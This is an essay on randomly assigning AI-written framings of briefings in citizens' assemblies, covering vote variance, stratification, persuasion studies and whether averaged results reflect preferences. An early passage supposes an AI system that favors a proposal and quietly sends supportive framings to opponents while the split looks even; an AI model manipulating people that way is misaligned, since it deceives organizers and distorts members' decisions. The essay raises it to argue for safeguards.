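If people respond differently to the same framing, a system that knows something about them can exploit the differences. Besides cancelling opposite effects, random assignment prevents this. Suppose that, of 100 members, 40 support the proposal whatever they read, 35 always oppose it, 15 support it only after reading framing A, and 10 support it only after reading framing B.

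| Who reads what | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone reads A | 55 |
| Everyone reads B | 50 |
| Even split at random | 52.5 on average |
| Each member reads the framing most likely to win support | 65 |
| Each member reads the framing least likely to win support | 40 |

A system that matched framings to people could move the result by up to 25 points, while switching the whole room between A and B moves it by only five. A random draw prevents this matching because a member's chance of receiving A no longer depends on who they are. If all 25 frame-sensitive members had reacted in the same direction, matching would have gained the system nothing over giving everyone the stronger framing.

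Real gains from tailoring seem much smaller than in this example. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, including their initial opinion and the reasons for it. This added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average, and no personalization method added more than one point. The choice of strategy mattered more, so at least for these models, an organizer should worry more about which framings are in the set than about which member receives which one.

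Other results are mixed. Argyle and colleagues tested messages on immigration and on schoolteachers' political views and found no clear advantage for tailored messages over generic ones, even though their study could have detected a difference of two points. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found no significant difference between the two.

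But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 was much more persuasive in debates when it knew its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, the odds that people moved toward their opponent's position were 81% higher when they debated GPT-4 than when they debated another human. Without it, the odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant. The study had 900 participants, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal data was only just significant (p = 0.04), so the much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues is probably the better guide to the typical gain.

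The gain may also vary by issue. Velez and colleagues cite an experiment by Tappin and others in which randomly chosen messages moved opinion on a basic income about as reliably as messages targeted to each person, but only the targeted messages had a clear effect on a policy related to immigration. Random assignment could remove most of the influence in a case like the immigration policy.

An AI system can also influence a group by choosing who receives which framing, without rewriting anything. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election, in which chatbots supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump had the strongest effects on people who initially opposed the candidate. A system that favored a proposal could send the supportive framing to the proposal's opponents and the critical one to members it was unlikely to sway.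 Half the members would still receive each framing, so the split would look even. This is a reason for organizers to assign the framings by a real random draw instead of letting the AI system hand them out in equal numbers.

Telling members about the tailoring is not an adequate substitute. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of political ads written to suit people's personalities. The ads kept their persuasive advantage even when a popup warned people about the targeting.

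Random assignment could have odd results if the framings were written for particular kinds of people. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals matched to the recipient's demographic group beat generic appeals in one of two studies. Appeals written for a different group did worse than generic ones in both. If an organizer asked an AI system for one briefing aimed at young renters and another aimed at retired homeowners, then assigned them at random, many members would receive a text plainly meant for someone else. It seems better to base the framings on aspects of the issue than on types of reader.

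The random draw also controls only what a member reads first. If members can then question a chatbot, it can adapt its answers to each member's objections, whatever framing they started with. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message by the same model. Organizers can withhold members' personal details from the chatbot, but they can't keep it from responding to what members tell it. Using only fixed texts would prevent this, but members would lose the chance to ask questions, which is what makes an AI briefing attractive.

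## What randomization turns into chance

Random assignment leaves each person as susceptible to framing as before. In the assembly of 100, the 25 frame-sensitive members still vote for the proposal after reading A and against it after reading B, whether a coin or an organizer picked the text. Only the total evens out, because some of the 25 read A and others read B. Pew Research Center accepts the same limit in its abortion question, which lists the answers from "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases" for half the sample and in reverse order for the other half.

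Bias is the gap between a reference result and the average result a procedure would give over many repetitions. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the original units (here, votes) and is roughly the typical distance between a single result and the average.

Suppose again that the proposal would get 50% support with no briefing, and measure bias from that figure. Giving everyone A produces 65% every time, which is a bias of 15 points with no variance. An even random split averages 52.5%, a bias of only 2.5 points, but the result varies. (This doesn't settle whether 52.5% is a better answer than 65% or 40%.) A shared draw also has a bias of 2.5 points, but each result is either 15 points too high or 10 points too low. An assembly that votes only once will get one of those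 two errors, so the small bias does little to help it.

### Working out the example

If the organizers toss a coin for each member, each frame-sensitive member adds either one vote or none, with equal probability. The average is half a vote and the actual number is always half a vote away from it, so the variance for one member is ½ × ½ = ¼. The variances of independent tosses add, which gives 25 × ¼ = 6.25 for the 25 frame-sensitive members. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 2.5 votes, or 2.5 percentage points in an assembly of 100. The other 75 members add nothing to the variance because they vote the same way whatever they read.

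The proposal needs 51 votes and has 40 certain votes, so it passes if at least 11 of the 25 read A. Twenty-five coin tosses have 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, equally likely outcomes. In about 7.1 million of them, ten or fewer read A. The proposal therefore fails about 21% of the time, even though its average support is above half. Nearly half of these failures are ties at 50 votes.

Giving each framing to exactly 50 members reduces the variation only modestly, because the organizers don't know which 25 members are frame-sensitive. An exact 50–50 split can still give A to 9 of the 25 and B to 16. The variance is multiplied by 75/99, where 75 is the number of members who are not frame-sensitive and 99 is one less than the size of the assembly. This lowers the variance to 4.73, the standard deviation to about 2.2 points, and the chance of failure to about 18%. If all 100 members were frame-sensitive,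 the factor would be zero and an exact split would remove the variation. If the organizers could identify the 25, they could give A to 12 or 13 of them and the proposal would always pass, but they can't identify them from a single vote.

Assigning framings by table, so that people who sit together read the same text, makes the variation much larger. Suppose there are five tables of 20, each with five frame-sensitive members, and the organizers toss a coin for each table. Each table that reads A adds five votes, so the total can only be 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 or 65. The votes added by each table have a variance of 5² × ¼ = 6.25, so the total has a variance of 31.25 and a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The proposal passes only if at least three of the five tables read A, which happens half the time.

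| Design | Standard deviation, in points | Chance that the proposal fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate coin toss for each member | 2.5 | 21% |
| Exactly 50 members per framing | 2.2 | 18% |
| Coin toss for each of five tables | 5.6 | 50% |
| Shared draw | 12.5 | 50% |

All four designs have the same average, 52.5%.

### How many independent assignments there are

These differences depend on the number of independent assignments among the people whose votes can change. If the 25 frame-sensitive members are spread evenly over *k* groups, and each group gets its own coin toss, the standard deviation is 12.5/√*k* points. That is 12.5 points for one group, where everyone shares a single draw, 5.6 for five groups, and 2.5 for 25 groups of one. If the frame-sensitive members cluster in a few groups, the standard deviation is larger than this formula gives.

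Real assemblies may have more than five tables. The *Members' Area* web page of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use, which met in 2023, lists fifteen tables at each of the first three meetings and fourteen at each of the next two. With fifteen tables, ten with two frame-sensitive members and five with one, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points and the proposal would fail 28% of the time. That is a modest drawback of letting people at a table work from the same text, though this assumes that they stay at the same table.

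With few tables, organizers shouldn't toss a separate coin for each one. *Low-order outcomes and clustered designs* (2024), a paper on experiments in which whole groups receive the same treatment, recommends fixing in advance how many groups get each version, because separate tosses could leave one version out entirely, as would happen one time in 16 with five tables. But five tables can't be divided evenly. If three read A, the proposal gets 55 votes and passes, and if two read A, it gets 50 and fails. Whoever chooses which framing gets the extra table decides the result, and choosing it by coin toss still leaves a 50% chance of failure. An even number of tables avoids this problem.

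Adding people helps only if it adds independent assignments. The next table uses the example's proportions (40% always in favor, 35% always against and 25% frame-sensitive), with a separate coin toss for each person.

| People voting | Frame-sensitive | Standard deviation, in points | Chance that the proposal fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 38% |
| 100 | 25 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 200 | 50 | 1.8 | 10% |
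| 1,000 | 250 | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 0.025 | practically zero |

With a million voters, the standard deviation is √250,000 × ½ = 250 votes, or 0.025 points. The average is 25,000 votes above half, so chance is very unlikely to reverse the result. Citizens' assemblies are at the small end of the table, partly because each additional participant is expensive, as *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes. They therefore gain the least from averaging, although they are the forums for which people most often propose AI briefings.

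If all voters share one draw, the standard deviation is 12.5 points, even with a million voters. California's ballots are an intermediate case, because one random alphabet fixes the rotation for the whole state. Ho and Imai point out that because the draw occurs only once, it is hard to estimate how much the results would have varied under other draws.

The same issue arises in experiments on deliberation. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether talking to a chatbot that asks reflective questions improves a later discussion. They had 1,173 participants in 391 groups of three, and everyone in a group prepared the same way. For their main result, they gave each group's discussion one score, so they compared 391 groups, not 1,173 people.

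### Votes with a threshold

Getting 50% instead of 53% makes an opinion poll slightly wrong, but it reverses the decision in an assembly that decides by majority. In the example, the proposal fails if 10 frame-sensitive members read A and passes if 11 do. The number is 10 or 11 in about 23% of draws, and in each of those draws a different coin toss for one member would have changed the outcome.

According to the report of the Irish Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use (2024), the decision on whether to recommend legalizing cannabis came down to a single vote. The assembly had 99 randomly selected members and a chairperson. Nothing suggests that framing decided the result, but if organizers had randomized the briefings, the framing given to one frame-sensitive member could have changed it. Most of the assembly's other recommendations passed with broad agreement, so the random assignment would have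 mattered little for those.

Under individual randomization, chance affects the outcome only when the threshold is near the average. If the proposal in the example needed 60 votes, at least 20 of the 25 frame-sensitive members would have to read A, which happens about once in 500 draws. The proposal would almost certainly fail, whereas under a shared draw it would still pass half the time. If the threshold were two-thirds, the proposal would fail under either framing, so the draw would not matter.

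### Balancing the groups in advance

Organizers can reduce the variation with stratified assignment, in which the experimenter divides people into groups with similar characteristics and then randomizes within each group (*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, 2024). For example, an organizer could survey members before the briefing, then randomly give framing A to half of the undecided members and half of the rest. This prevents most of the undecided members from reading the same framing by chance.

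Stratifying helps more when the characteristic is a better predictor of frame sensitivity. Suppose 50 members are undecided and they include 20 of the 25 frame-sensitive members. Stratifying lowers the standard deviation only from about 2.2 to 2.1 points, and the proposal still fails about one time in six. But if only 30 members are undecided and they include all 25, the standard deviation falls to 1.0. The proposal then fails only if the other five undecided members all read A, leaving ten copies of A for the 25. This happens about 2% of the time.

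Stratifying seems to have little downside. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) shows that, before the sample is known, stratifying can't make the variance of an effect estimate higher than it would be with a simple even split. Organizers also already have much of the information they need to stratify, since they usually set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political opinion when they select the members.

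Those characteristics may be poor predictors, however. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, studied which characteristics organizers should use to select members. Panels balanced on demographics matched the candidate pool's range of concern about climate change no better than simple random samples did, even when the researchers also balanced political alignment. The study concerned choosing members rather than assigning framings, but it suggests that balancing age and gender may do little to balance frame sensitivity. Asking members directly how firmly they hold their views would probably work better.

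Another option is to reject unlucky draws. *Optimal Rerandomization via a Criterion that Provides Insurance Against Failed Experiments* (2019) notes that both independent coin tosses and random assignment to equal-sized groups can produce very different groups, and that experimenters have long excluded such assignments in advance. An organizer might draw again whenever initial support for the proposal differs by more than five points between the two groups. The organizer has to fix the rule before the first draw, because otherwise they could keep drawing until they get an assignment that suits them.

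Dropouts can also upset the balance between framing groups before the vote. *Alternates, Assemble!* reports that dropout rates differed between demographic groups across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. It is therefore safer to assign framings to the members who turn up than to everyone on the original list.

### Comparing the groups afterwards

Splitting the room lets organizers see whether the framing mattered, which they can't do with a fixed version or a shared draw. Pew often writes two versions of a question and gives each to a random half of its sample. Since the halves are otherwise essentially alike, a significant difference between their answers must come from the wording. In January 2002, Pew asked whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When the alternative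 was "the war on terrorism", 33% chose domestic policy and 52% the war on terrorism. Anyone who saw only one version would have misjudged how firm the public's priorities were.

The same comparison can measure order effects. On questions where people tick every answer that applies, Pew Research Center (2019) found an average order effect of 3 percentage points across 21 surveys, but in one case the effect was 15 points.

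An assembly could do this by giving the readers of A and B ballot papers in different colors, which keeps individual votes secret. In the example, about 65% of A's readers and 40% of B's readers would vote for the proposal. The organizers could then publish the result with a warning that the proposal passed with 53 votes but would probably have failed if everyone had read B. This seems much more useful to a government than the figure of 53 alone. It is best to compare the groups in a private poll between the reading and the discussion, because members who talk to each other pass the framings on.

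The comparison also helps estimate how much chance could have moved the result. If a framing moves everyone it affects in the same direction, a gap of 25 points means that about 25 of the 100 members are frame-sensitive, and the standard deviation under separate coin tosses is √25 × ½ = 2.5 votes. If framings move people both ways, the gap understates the number of frame-sensitive members. In the earlier example of 15 members whom only A wins over and 10 whom only B wins over, the expected gap is 5 points, but the standard deviation is still 2.5 votes.

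This check is weak mainly because assemblies are small. With 50 people per framing, the gap between the groups must be nearly 20 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Even the 25-point effect in the example would pass the test only about three-quarters of the time, and a 10-point effect, which could easily decide a close vote, would usually fail it. Finding no significant difference is therefore not evidence that framing didn't matter.

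Assignment by table makes this worse. If two of five tables read one framing and three read the other, there are only ten ways to choose the two tables. Even the most lopsided result would come up by chance one time in ten, so the comparison could never reach the conventional 5% significance level. Organizers who want a usable warning need more tables or individual assignment. They could also test the framings beforehand on a larger sample of the public, though people outside the assembly may react differently from members who have studied the issue.

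### Should a decision depend on a draw?

The argument for accepting this much chance is that nobody can control the result. A designer who favors the proposal and can choose one framing for everyone can guarantee that it passes by choosing A. If a fair coin toss decides each member's framing, the proposal has a 79% chance of passing, whatever the designer wants. Peter Stone makes a general version of this argument in *The Luck of the Draw*, a book on deciding by lottery. A lottery keeps both good and bad reasons from affecting a decision, so Stone considers it appropriate when the bad reasons it blocks outweigh the good ones it loses. By this standard, it makes sense to randomize between framings of similar quality. But if A is accurate and B is misleading, a coin toss would ignore a good reason to give everyone A.

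Many people nonetheless dislike leaving serious decisions to chance. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes how Michigan's highest court reprimanded a judge who had settled a custody dispute over Christmas with a coin toss. Another American judge was censured for using a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. Critics of the second judge objected to the lack of reasons, which they said a court owes people, rather than to the sentence itself. Someone who loses an assembly vote because 10 members rather than 11 read A could make the same complaint.

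Keren and Teigen also ran experiments on this reluctance. In one, students read about a hospital with one intensive care place and two patients, an older woman and the young driver who had caused their accident. Of the students asked to judge the arguments, 59% thought they were equally strong for both patients, but only 17% of those asked to choose what to do wanted to flip a coin. In a later experiment with the same story, 30% accepted a coin, 67% accepted "a random device" and 78% accepted giving both patients an equal chance. Support for randomizing therefore depends on how it is framed, and organizers may get a more favorable answer if they ask members to approve "equal chances for each framing" than if they mention coin tosses.

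People were more willing to accept chance when they had reason to distrust the person deciding. In a story about two patients who needed the same kidney, participants rated the acceptability of a coin toss at 3.7 out of 10. When the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients, the average rating rose to 5.5. An AI system whose slant nobody can measure is arguably more like the related doctor, which favors randomizing. But even with the related doctor, participants rated the coin toss only slightly above the middle of the scale.

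The objection also has less force here than in the hospital, because the draw determines what people read and they still decide how to vote. The outcome would depend on the framing just as much without a draw, but members could then ask whoever picked the framing to explain the choice. A shared draw is the hardest to defend, because it replaces one person's power over the outcome with an even chance of either result. With a million separate draws, chance has almost no effect on the total. An assembly of 100 falls in between, and its organizers could reasonably agree before the vote to treat a result within a few votes of the threshold as inconclusive.

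## Whether the average shows what people want

With enough separate draws, chance has little effect and the vote will be close to the average over the framings, which is 52.5% in the running example. This figure may not be the share of people who really want the proposal. It counts half of the 25 frame-sensitive members as supporters only because half of them read framing A, and the number of them who really want the proposal could be higher or lower.

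### What two framings can reveal

Goldin and Reck, whose privacy case supplied the example's percentages, built a model for this kind of question. Each person prefers one of two options but chooses under only one of two framings, so nobody observes what he or she would have chosen under the other. They make four assumptions:

- The framing doesn't change which option a person prefers.
- The framing a person sees is unrelated to how he or she would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
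- Anyone who would choose the same option under both framings prefers that option.
- The framing moves everyone it affects in the same direction (frame monotonicity).

In the privacy case, 40% of customers let the company use their data when they have to opt in. These customers went against the default, so they would also give permission if it were the default. When customers have to opt out, 35% refuse, and by the same reasoning they would refuse under either policy. So 75% of customers choose consistently, and 53.3% of those (40/75) want to give permission. The calculation works without identifying which individuals are consistent, because random assignment makes the customers who see each policy representative of all customers.

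The other 25% go along with the default, so their choices don't show what they want. If a share *q* of them prefer to give permission, true support is 40 + 25*q* percent, which ranges from 40% to 65%. The average of 52.5% is correct only if *q* is one half.

This is the formula for the average vote when a share *w* of the members read framing A, with *q* in place of *w*. The organizers choose *w*, but *q* is a fact about the members that the organizers don't know. If they reported the average as the public's view, they would be substituting their choice of *w* for the unknown *q*.

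The range also depends heavily on frame monotonicity. Without that assumption, the same two percentages are compatible with true support anywhere from 5% to 100%. The lower limit is 5% because 40% and 65% add up to 105%, so at least 5% of people must give permission under both policies.

Researchers can partly check the assumption that a framing shifts everyone's choices in the same direction by looking for a subgroup that moves the opposite way. Goldin and Reck do this with pension data in their *Online Appendix* (2018) and find no such group. An assembly of 100 people is too small for this check.

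### Which way frame-sensitive people lean

The pension data come from a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for its pension plan, and 49.1% did. The firm then began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out, and participation rose to 85.9%. The firm didn't assign the two defaults at random, but employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. The reasoning from the privacy case implies that 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either default, and that 77.7% of those wanted to be in the plan.

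Goldin and Reck estimated the preferences of the frame-sensitive employees in two ways. First, they assumed that these employees want the same things as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race. On that assumption, 71% of the frame-sensitive employees and 75% of all employees preferred to enroll. Second, they assumed instead that people stay with the default unless they care enough about the decision to make the effort of switching. This gave estimates of 56% and 69%.

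The simple average of the two participation rates is 67.5%, so it is two to eight points too low. An error of this size doesn't change the conclusion that most employees wanted a pension, but it could easily reverse the result of a close vote.

Frame-sensitive people may not be evenly split in what they want, because the traits that make people sensitive to a framing can also affect their preferences. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrollment. In an assembly, the frame-sensitive members might be those who know least about a proposal, and some of them might be among the people it would affect most.

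Another way to learn about these people is to make the choice easier and see what they choose. In a hypothetical extension of the privacy case, customers become less sensitive to the default, perhaps because the company simplifies its settings. Now 45% give permission under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. The consistent group has grown from 75% to 95% of customers, and only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to give permission. True support is therefore between 45% and 50%, so the original average of 52.5% wrongly suggested that a majority wanted to give permission.

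An assembly could try something similar by giving some members more time with the briefing. But the method assumes that the extra time changes only how easily the framing sways people, not what they prefer. That assumption is hard to defend in an assembly, where members spend time on an issue partly so that they can change their minds.

### A majority under both framings

If two framings move people in different directions, a proposal that wins under both may still not be what most people want. Suppose an assembly has to choose between options X and Y.

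| Share of members | Choice after framing A | Choice after framing B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | X | X |
| 5% | Y | Y |
| 35% | X | Y |
| 35% | Y | X |
| Total for X | 60% | 60% |

X gets 60% under either framing, so it also averages 60% under any mixture of the two. The organizers would find only chance differences between the readers of A and the readers of B, which makes the result look unusually robust. But we can infer only from the consistent choices that 25% prefer X and 5% prefer Y. If the other 70% all prefer Y, then X wins even though 75% of the assembly prefers Y.

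This could happen if each framing exaggerates the benefits of X for a different group. For example, framing A might overstate the savings for renters and framing B the savings for homeowners, with each group making up 35% of the assembly. Both groups would choose Y if they had accurate figures, but each votes for X when it reads the framing that overstates its own savings.

Goldin and Reck prove that such a reversal is possible but don't show that it is common. In this example, Y would have a majority only if at least 46 of every 70 frame-sensitive members preferred it. Agreement between two framings is still some evidence of support for X, but much weaker evidence if the organizers don't know how many people changed their votes in each direction.

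### Attitudes without settled preferences

So far, we have assumed that frame-sensitive members have preferences that are merely hard to observe. Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, argues that on political questions there may be no definite preferences to observe, because citizens have only attitudes. They have real feelings about poverty, waste and fairness, but these don't add up to a complete and consistent ranking of policies, and different wordings of a question bring out different attitudes. On this view, *q* doesn't exist.

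Bartels's most striking evidence comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, which tested different names for government programs between 1984 and 1986. Each year, 20% to 25% of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63% to 65% of a separate random group said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Bartels sees no way to decide which wording gives the more appropriate result, and it is even less clear why the midpoint between them, about 43%, would be better than either.

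Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* describes the switch between "welfare" and "poor" as one that doesn't obviously change the question's meaning. But some respondents may think of different programs when they hear the two phrases, and so partly answer different questions. *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* is named for the assumption that respondents think of the same programs in both cases.

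Pollsters sometimes combine the answers to such wordings. In *Government Welfare poll results* (2024), an American survey asked a random part of its sample about welfare programs and the rest about assistance programs, then gave one set of percentages for both. For example, 56% said poor people don't get enough. Readers can't tell from this figure whether the two groups largely agreed or were 40 points apart.

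Wording can change people's answers even when two versions of a question seem to mean the same thing. In three experiments in the 1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. In a 1997 survey, respondents rated "pro-life people" and "pro-choice people" much more warmly than "opponents of abortion" and "supporters of abortion", and the labels affected well-informed respondents too.

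Bartels's evidence is strong for people whose answers change, but it doesn't show that everyone lacks settled preferences. If the word "welfare" moved everyone it affected in the same direction, at least 20% of respondents wanted more spending under both names and at least 35% didn't want it under either. More than half would then have given the same answer both times, though a third wording might have shifted some of them.

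### When a framing adds a reason

Support on a question about Communist newspaper reporters rose from 36% to 73% when a question about American reporters came first. This result doesn't fit very well with a widely held belief, described by Druckman, that framing effects show people basing their political preferences on arbitrary information.

Bartels imagines a referendum on the issue and suspects that most observers would regard 73% as the more legitimate result. The earlier question reminded people of reciprocity, which they accepted as relevant. If this is right, the average of 54.5% is a poor compromise, because it gives the answers of people who hadn't thought about reciprocity the same weight as the answers of people who had.

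Goldin and Reck's first assumption rules out cases like this. They give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what the person wants, so it isn't a framing in their sense. A good reason can also change what a person wants. Their calculations therefore suit equivalency framings better than the emphasis framings that probably dominate an AI-written briefing.

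The version with the most reasons may still give the wrong answer. Bartels points out that nobody can raise every relevant consideration, so somebody has to decide which ones to include. Adding a reason may not remove the order effect either. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1947 survey of Americans that varied the order of two questions, one about whether labor unions should be allowed to contribute to political campaigns and the other about whether businesses should.

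| Question asked first | Would allow unions | Would allow businesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unions | 23% | 24% |
| Businesses | 16% | 14% |

Stark and colleagues attribute the effect to a norm of even-handedness, which respondents tend to think of only when they reach the second question. Both groups treated unions and businesses almost equally, but one group allowed more contributions than the other. The norm requires the two answers to match but doesn't determine what they should be. This supports Bartels, since people with the same two questions and the same principle in mind still answered differently.

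Stark and colleagues repeated the 1940s experiment between 2013 and 2015 and found the same pattern. Among Americans, 43% would allow union contributions if that question came first and 38% if it came second.

It seems sensible for an assembly to ask what information each framing adds. If replacing "not allow" with "forbid" changes the vote, at least one of the two wordings distorts it, because members have learned nothing new. If a framing adds a true and relevant fact, at least part of its effect comes from information, though it can still mislead by leaving out facts on the other side. The word "welfare" is harder to judge. If it makes people think of wasted money, whether it informs or misleads them depends on how much money the programs waste.

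### Counting only choices that hold

Economists have a reply to Bartels that doesn't depend on hidden preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose relying on people's choices only where those choices agree. A person unambiguously chooses X over Y if they never choose Y when X is available, whatever the framing. Where choices conflict, the analyst treats them as giving no clear guidance. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this is the most discriminating standard that never overrules a person's own choices.

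In the running example, 40 members unambiguously support the proposal, 35 unambiguously oppose it, and the choices of the other 25 are ambiguous. These supporters outnumber the opponents but are not a majority of the assembly. Bernheim and Rangel's standard doesn't settle how to combine the members' views, because they designed it for judging what is better for one person.

The assembly would have to estimate these totals as Goldin and Reck do. If we treat the members as a random sample of the public, with 50 readers per framing, the formula in Goldin and Reck's appendix gives the 53.3% figure a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the organizers couldn't tell whether most people with consistent views support the proposal.

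Adding framings can only reduce the number of unambiguous choices. Suppose a third framing, C, gets 35% support, and everyone who rejects the proposal after reading B also rejects it after reading C. Now 35 members support the proposal under all three framings, 35 oppose it under all three, and 30 are ambiguous. An AI system can write any number of framings, and if enough of them are extreme, few choices might remain unambiguous.

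Bernheim and Rangel would allow an analyst to discard choices that people made after misunderstanding their options. In one of their examples, a man chooses X after hearing both options described aloud, but chooses Y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, they would rely on the first choice. An assembly's organizers could similarly quiz members after the briefing. If most readers of one framing got the proposal's cost wrong, the organizers would have a good reason to disregard the votes that followed it, whichever way those readers voted.

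They are more skeptical of following whatever a person chooses most often. One problem is that anyone can add variations of a presentation, so a count of framings depends on how many versions of each exist. Another is that an unusual presentation may be the only one that people understand properly. Both objections apply equally to an average over framings.

A book review from the Independent Institute gives an example of how much the average can depend on which wordings are included. In surveys ahead of the 1991 Gulf War, nearly two in three Americans would "use military force", but under half would "engage in combat" and under 30% would "go to war". Average support across all three wordings was below half, but without "go to war" it was probably above half.

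### Averaging as a fair procedure

Organizers could instead defend the average without claiming that it measures anything. An assembly has to reach a decision even if some members have no settled view, and with equal weights, the same number of people read each framing. In the running example, each side then gets half of the 25 frame-sensitive votes, on average. This is a reasonable way to treat votes that would otherwise go to whichever side chose the briefing.

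With two framings and a simple majority, the side with more consistent supporters is expected to win, because the frame-sensitive votes divide equally on average. In the example, consistent members favor the proposal by 40 to 35, and splitting the other votes evenly gives it 52.5% to 47.5%. The average therefore favors the same side as a count of only consistent choices would, and organizers don't have to find out who is consistent. In a small assembly, chance can still reverse the result.

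The property does not hold when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. As Goldin and Reck note, randomizing between two wordings of a referendum moves the result closer to 50% than the vote among consistent voters. Suppose that of 100 members, 52 always support a proposal, 23 always oppose it and 25 are frame-sensitive. Support among consistent members is 69%, enough for a two-thirds requirement. With an even split between the framings, average support is only 64.5%, so the proposal would probably fail. Randomizing therefore favors the status quo in this case, even though it seems neutral.

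The property can also fail with more than two framings. In the example with framing C, the consistent members are tied at 35 to 35, but average support over the three framings is 46.7%, so the proposal would probably lose. On average, each of the five members who support it under A and B but not C counts as two-thirds of a supporter, and each of the 25 who support it only under A counts as one-third.

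Weighting framings equally doesn't make a poor set of framings fair, as the dispute over the wording of Houston's 1997 referendum on affirmative action suggests. Bartels argues that democratic theory needs moral grounds for preferring one framing to another. Those grounds can't include how well a framing reflects people's preferences, because whether people have such preferences is the question at issue. Bartels also doubts that a few days of deliberation would reconcile people's attitudes to "welfare" and "assistance to the poor".

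Organizers can judge framings by their reasons and still average the results if they do the judging first. They could reject framings that contain falsehoods or omit facts that members would clearly want to know, then randomize among the rest. They could accurately report that the proposal passed under a rule the assembly had agreed on, with support from 65% of the members who read A and 40% of those who read B, but it would still be inaccurate to say that 52.5% of the public wants it.

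## Giving each person several framings

Randomizing framings across participants balances them only over the group as a whole, while showing each participant both framings leaves that person to weigh them. The two designs can produce different results from the same pair of texts.

In the assembly of 100, an even random split gives framing A about half of the 25 frame-sensitive votes, however good A's reasons are. When all 25 read both framings, the proposal gets 60 votes if 20 of them find A's reasons more convincing, and 45 if only five do. Showing both framings therefore lets the frame-sensitive members decide the outcome themselves, although a persuasive text can still mislead them.

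### Both framings at once

Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, studied how opinions hold up over several weeks, and the first session of their experiment also compared these two designs. They asked 547 people, a mix of Northwestern University students and older adults from the area, how strongly they supported government health insurance for everyone. Just beforehand, some read two articles about inequalities in health care, a framing that favors universal insurance. Others read two articles about its costs, one article of each kind, or two articles unrelated to politics. In a pretest, a separate group rated the inequality and cost arguments as about equally effective.

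| Articles in the first session | Average support, on a seven-point scale |
| --- | --- |
| Two on inequality | 5.54 |
| Two on costs | 3.66 |
| One of each | 4.80 |
| Neither | 4.80 |

(Each figure is a simple average of the groups that read the same kind of article.)

An even mix of people who read only about inequality and people who read only about costs would average 4.60, slightly below the 4.80 of people who read neither. With about 50 people in each of the study's eleven groups, that gap could easily be due to chance. So both designs produce averages close to what they would have been without any framing, but they differ in how they affect individuals. People who read one framing ended up almost two points away from people who read the other, while people who read both had the same average as the control group. Some of the people who read both may still have moved up and others down,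 which would not show up in the average.

The framings also affected opinions on other issues. Compared with the control group, people who read about inequality were generally more favorable to immigration and to higher taxes for government services, and people who read about costs were generally less favorable to them. These effects largely cancelled out among people who read both framings. When an assembly votes on several related proposals, the framing of one briefing is therefore likely to influence votes on the other proposals.

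### Strong and weak framings

The health care framings cancelled partly because the researchers had picked two that were equally effective. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, studied framings of unequal strength. They prepared a strong and a weak framing for each side of two issues, the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. On urban growth, the strong framings were preserving open space (in favor of limits) and the economic costs (against). The weak ones were a sense of community (in favor) and voters' lack of competence to decide the question (against).

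"Strong" here means that people find a framing effective. Researchers usually establish this by asking a separate group to rate the framings in advance. Druckman and colleagues give free speech and public safety as examples of strong framings for a rally, and temporary traffic disruption as a weak one.

Chong and Druckman found that the strength of a framing mattered more than how often people saw it. When people saw competing framings together, a strong one influenced them more than a weak one, even if the weak one was repeated. The competition reduced framing effects but did not eliminate them.

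Organizers therefore can't balance a briefing by counting words or paragraphs. If an AI system writes 200 words on open space and 200 words on voters' competence, the briefing looks even but favors the side with the stronger framing. Randomizing the two framings across members would not fix this. Organizers can test framings beforehand and pair those of similar strength, as Druckman and colleagues did. But if one side's best honest argument is weaker, weakening the other side's argument to match it would mislead members about the state of the debate. A framing that tests as strong can also be false, since the people rating its effectiveness aren't checking its facts.

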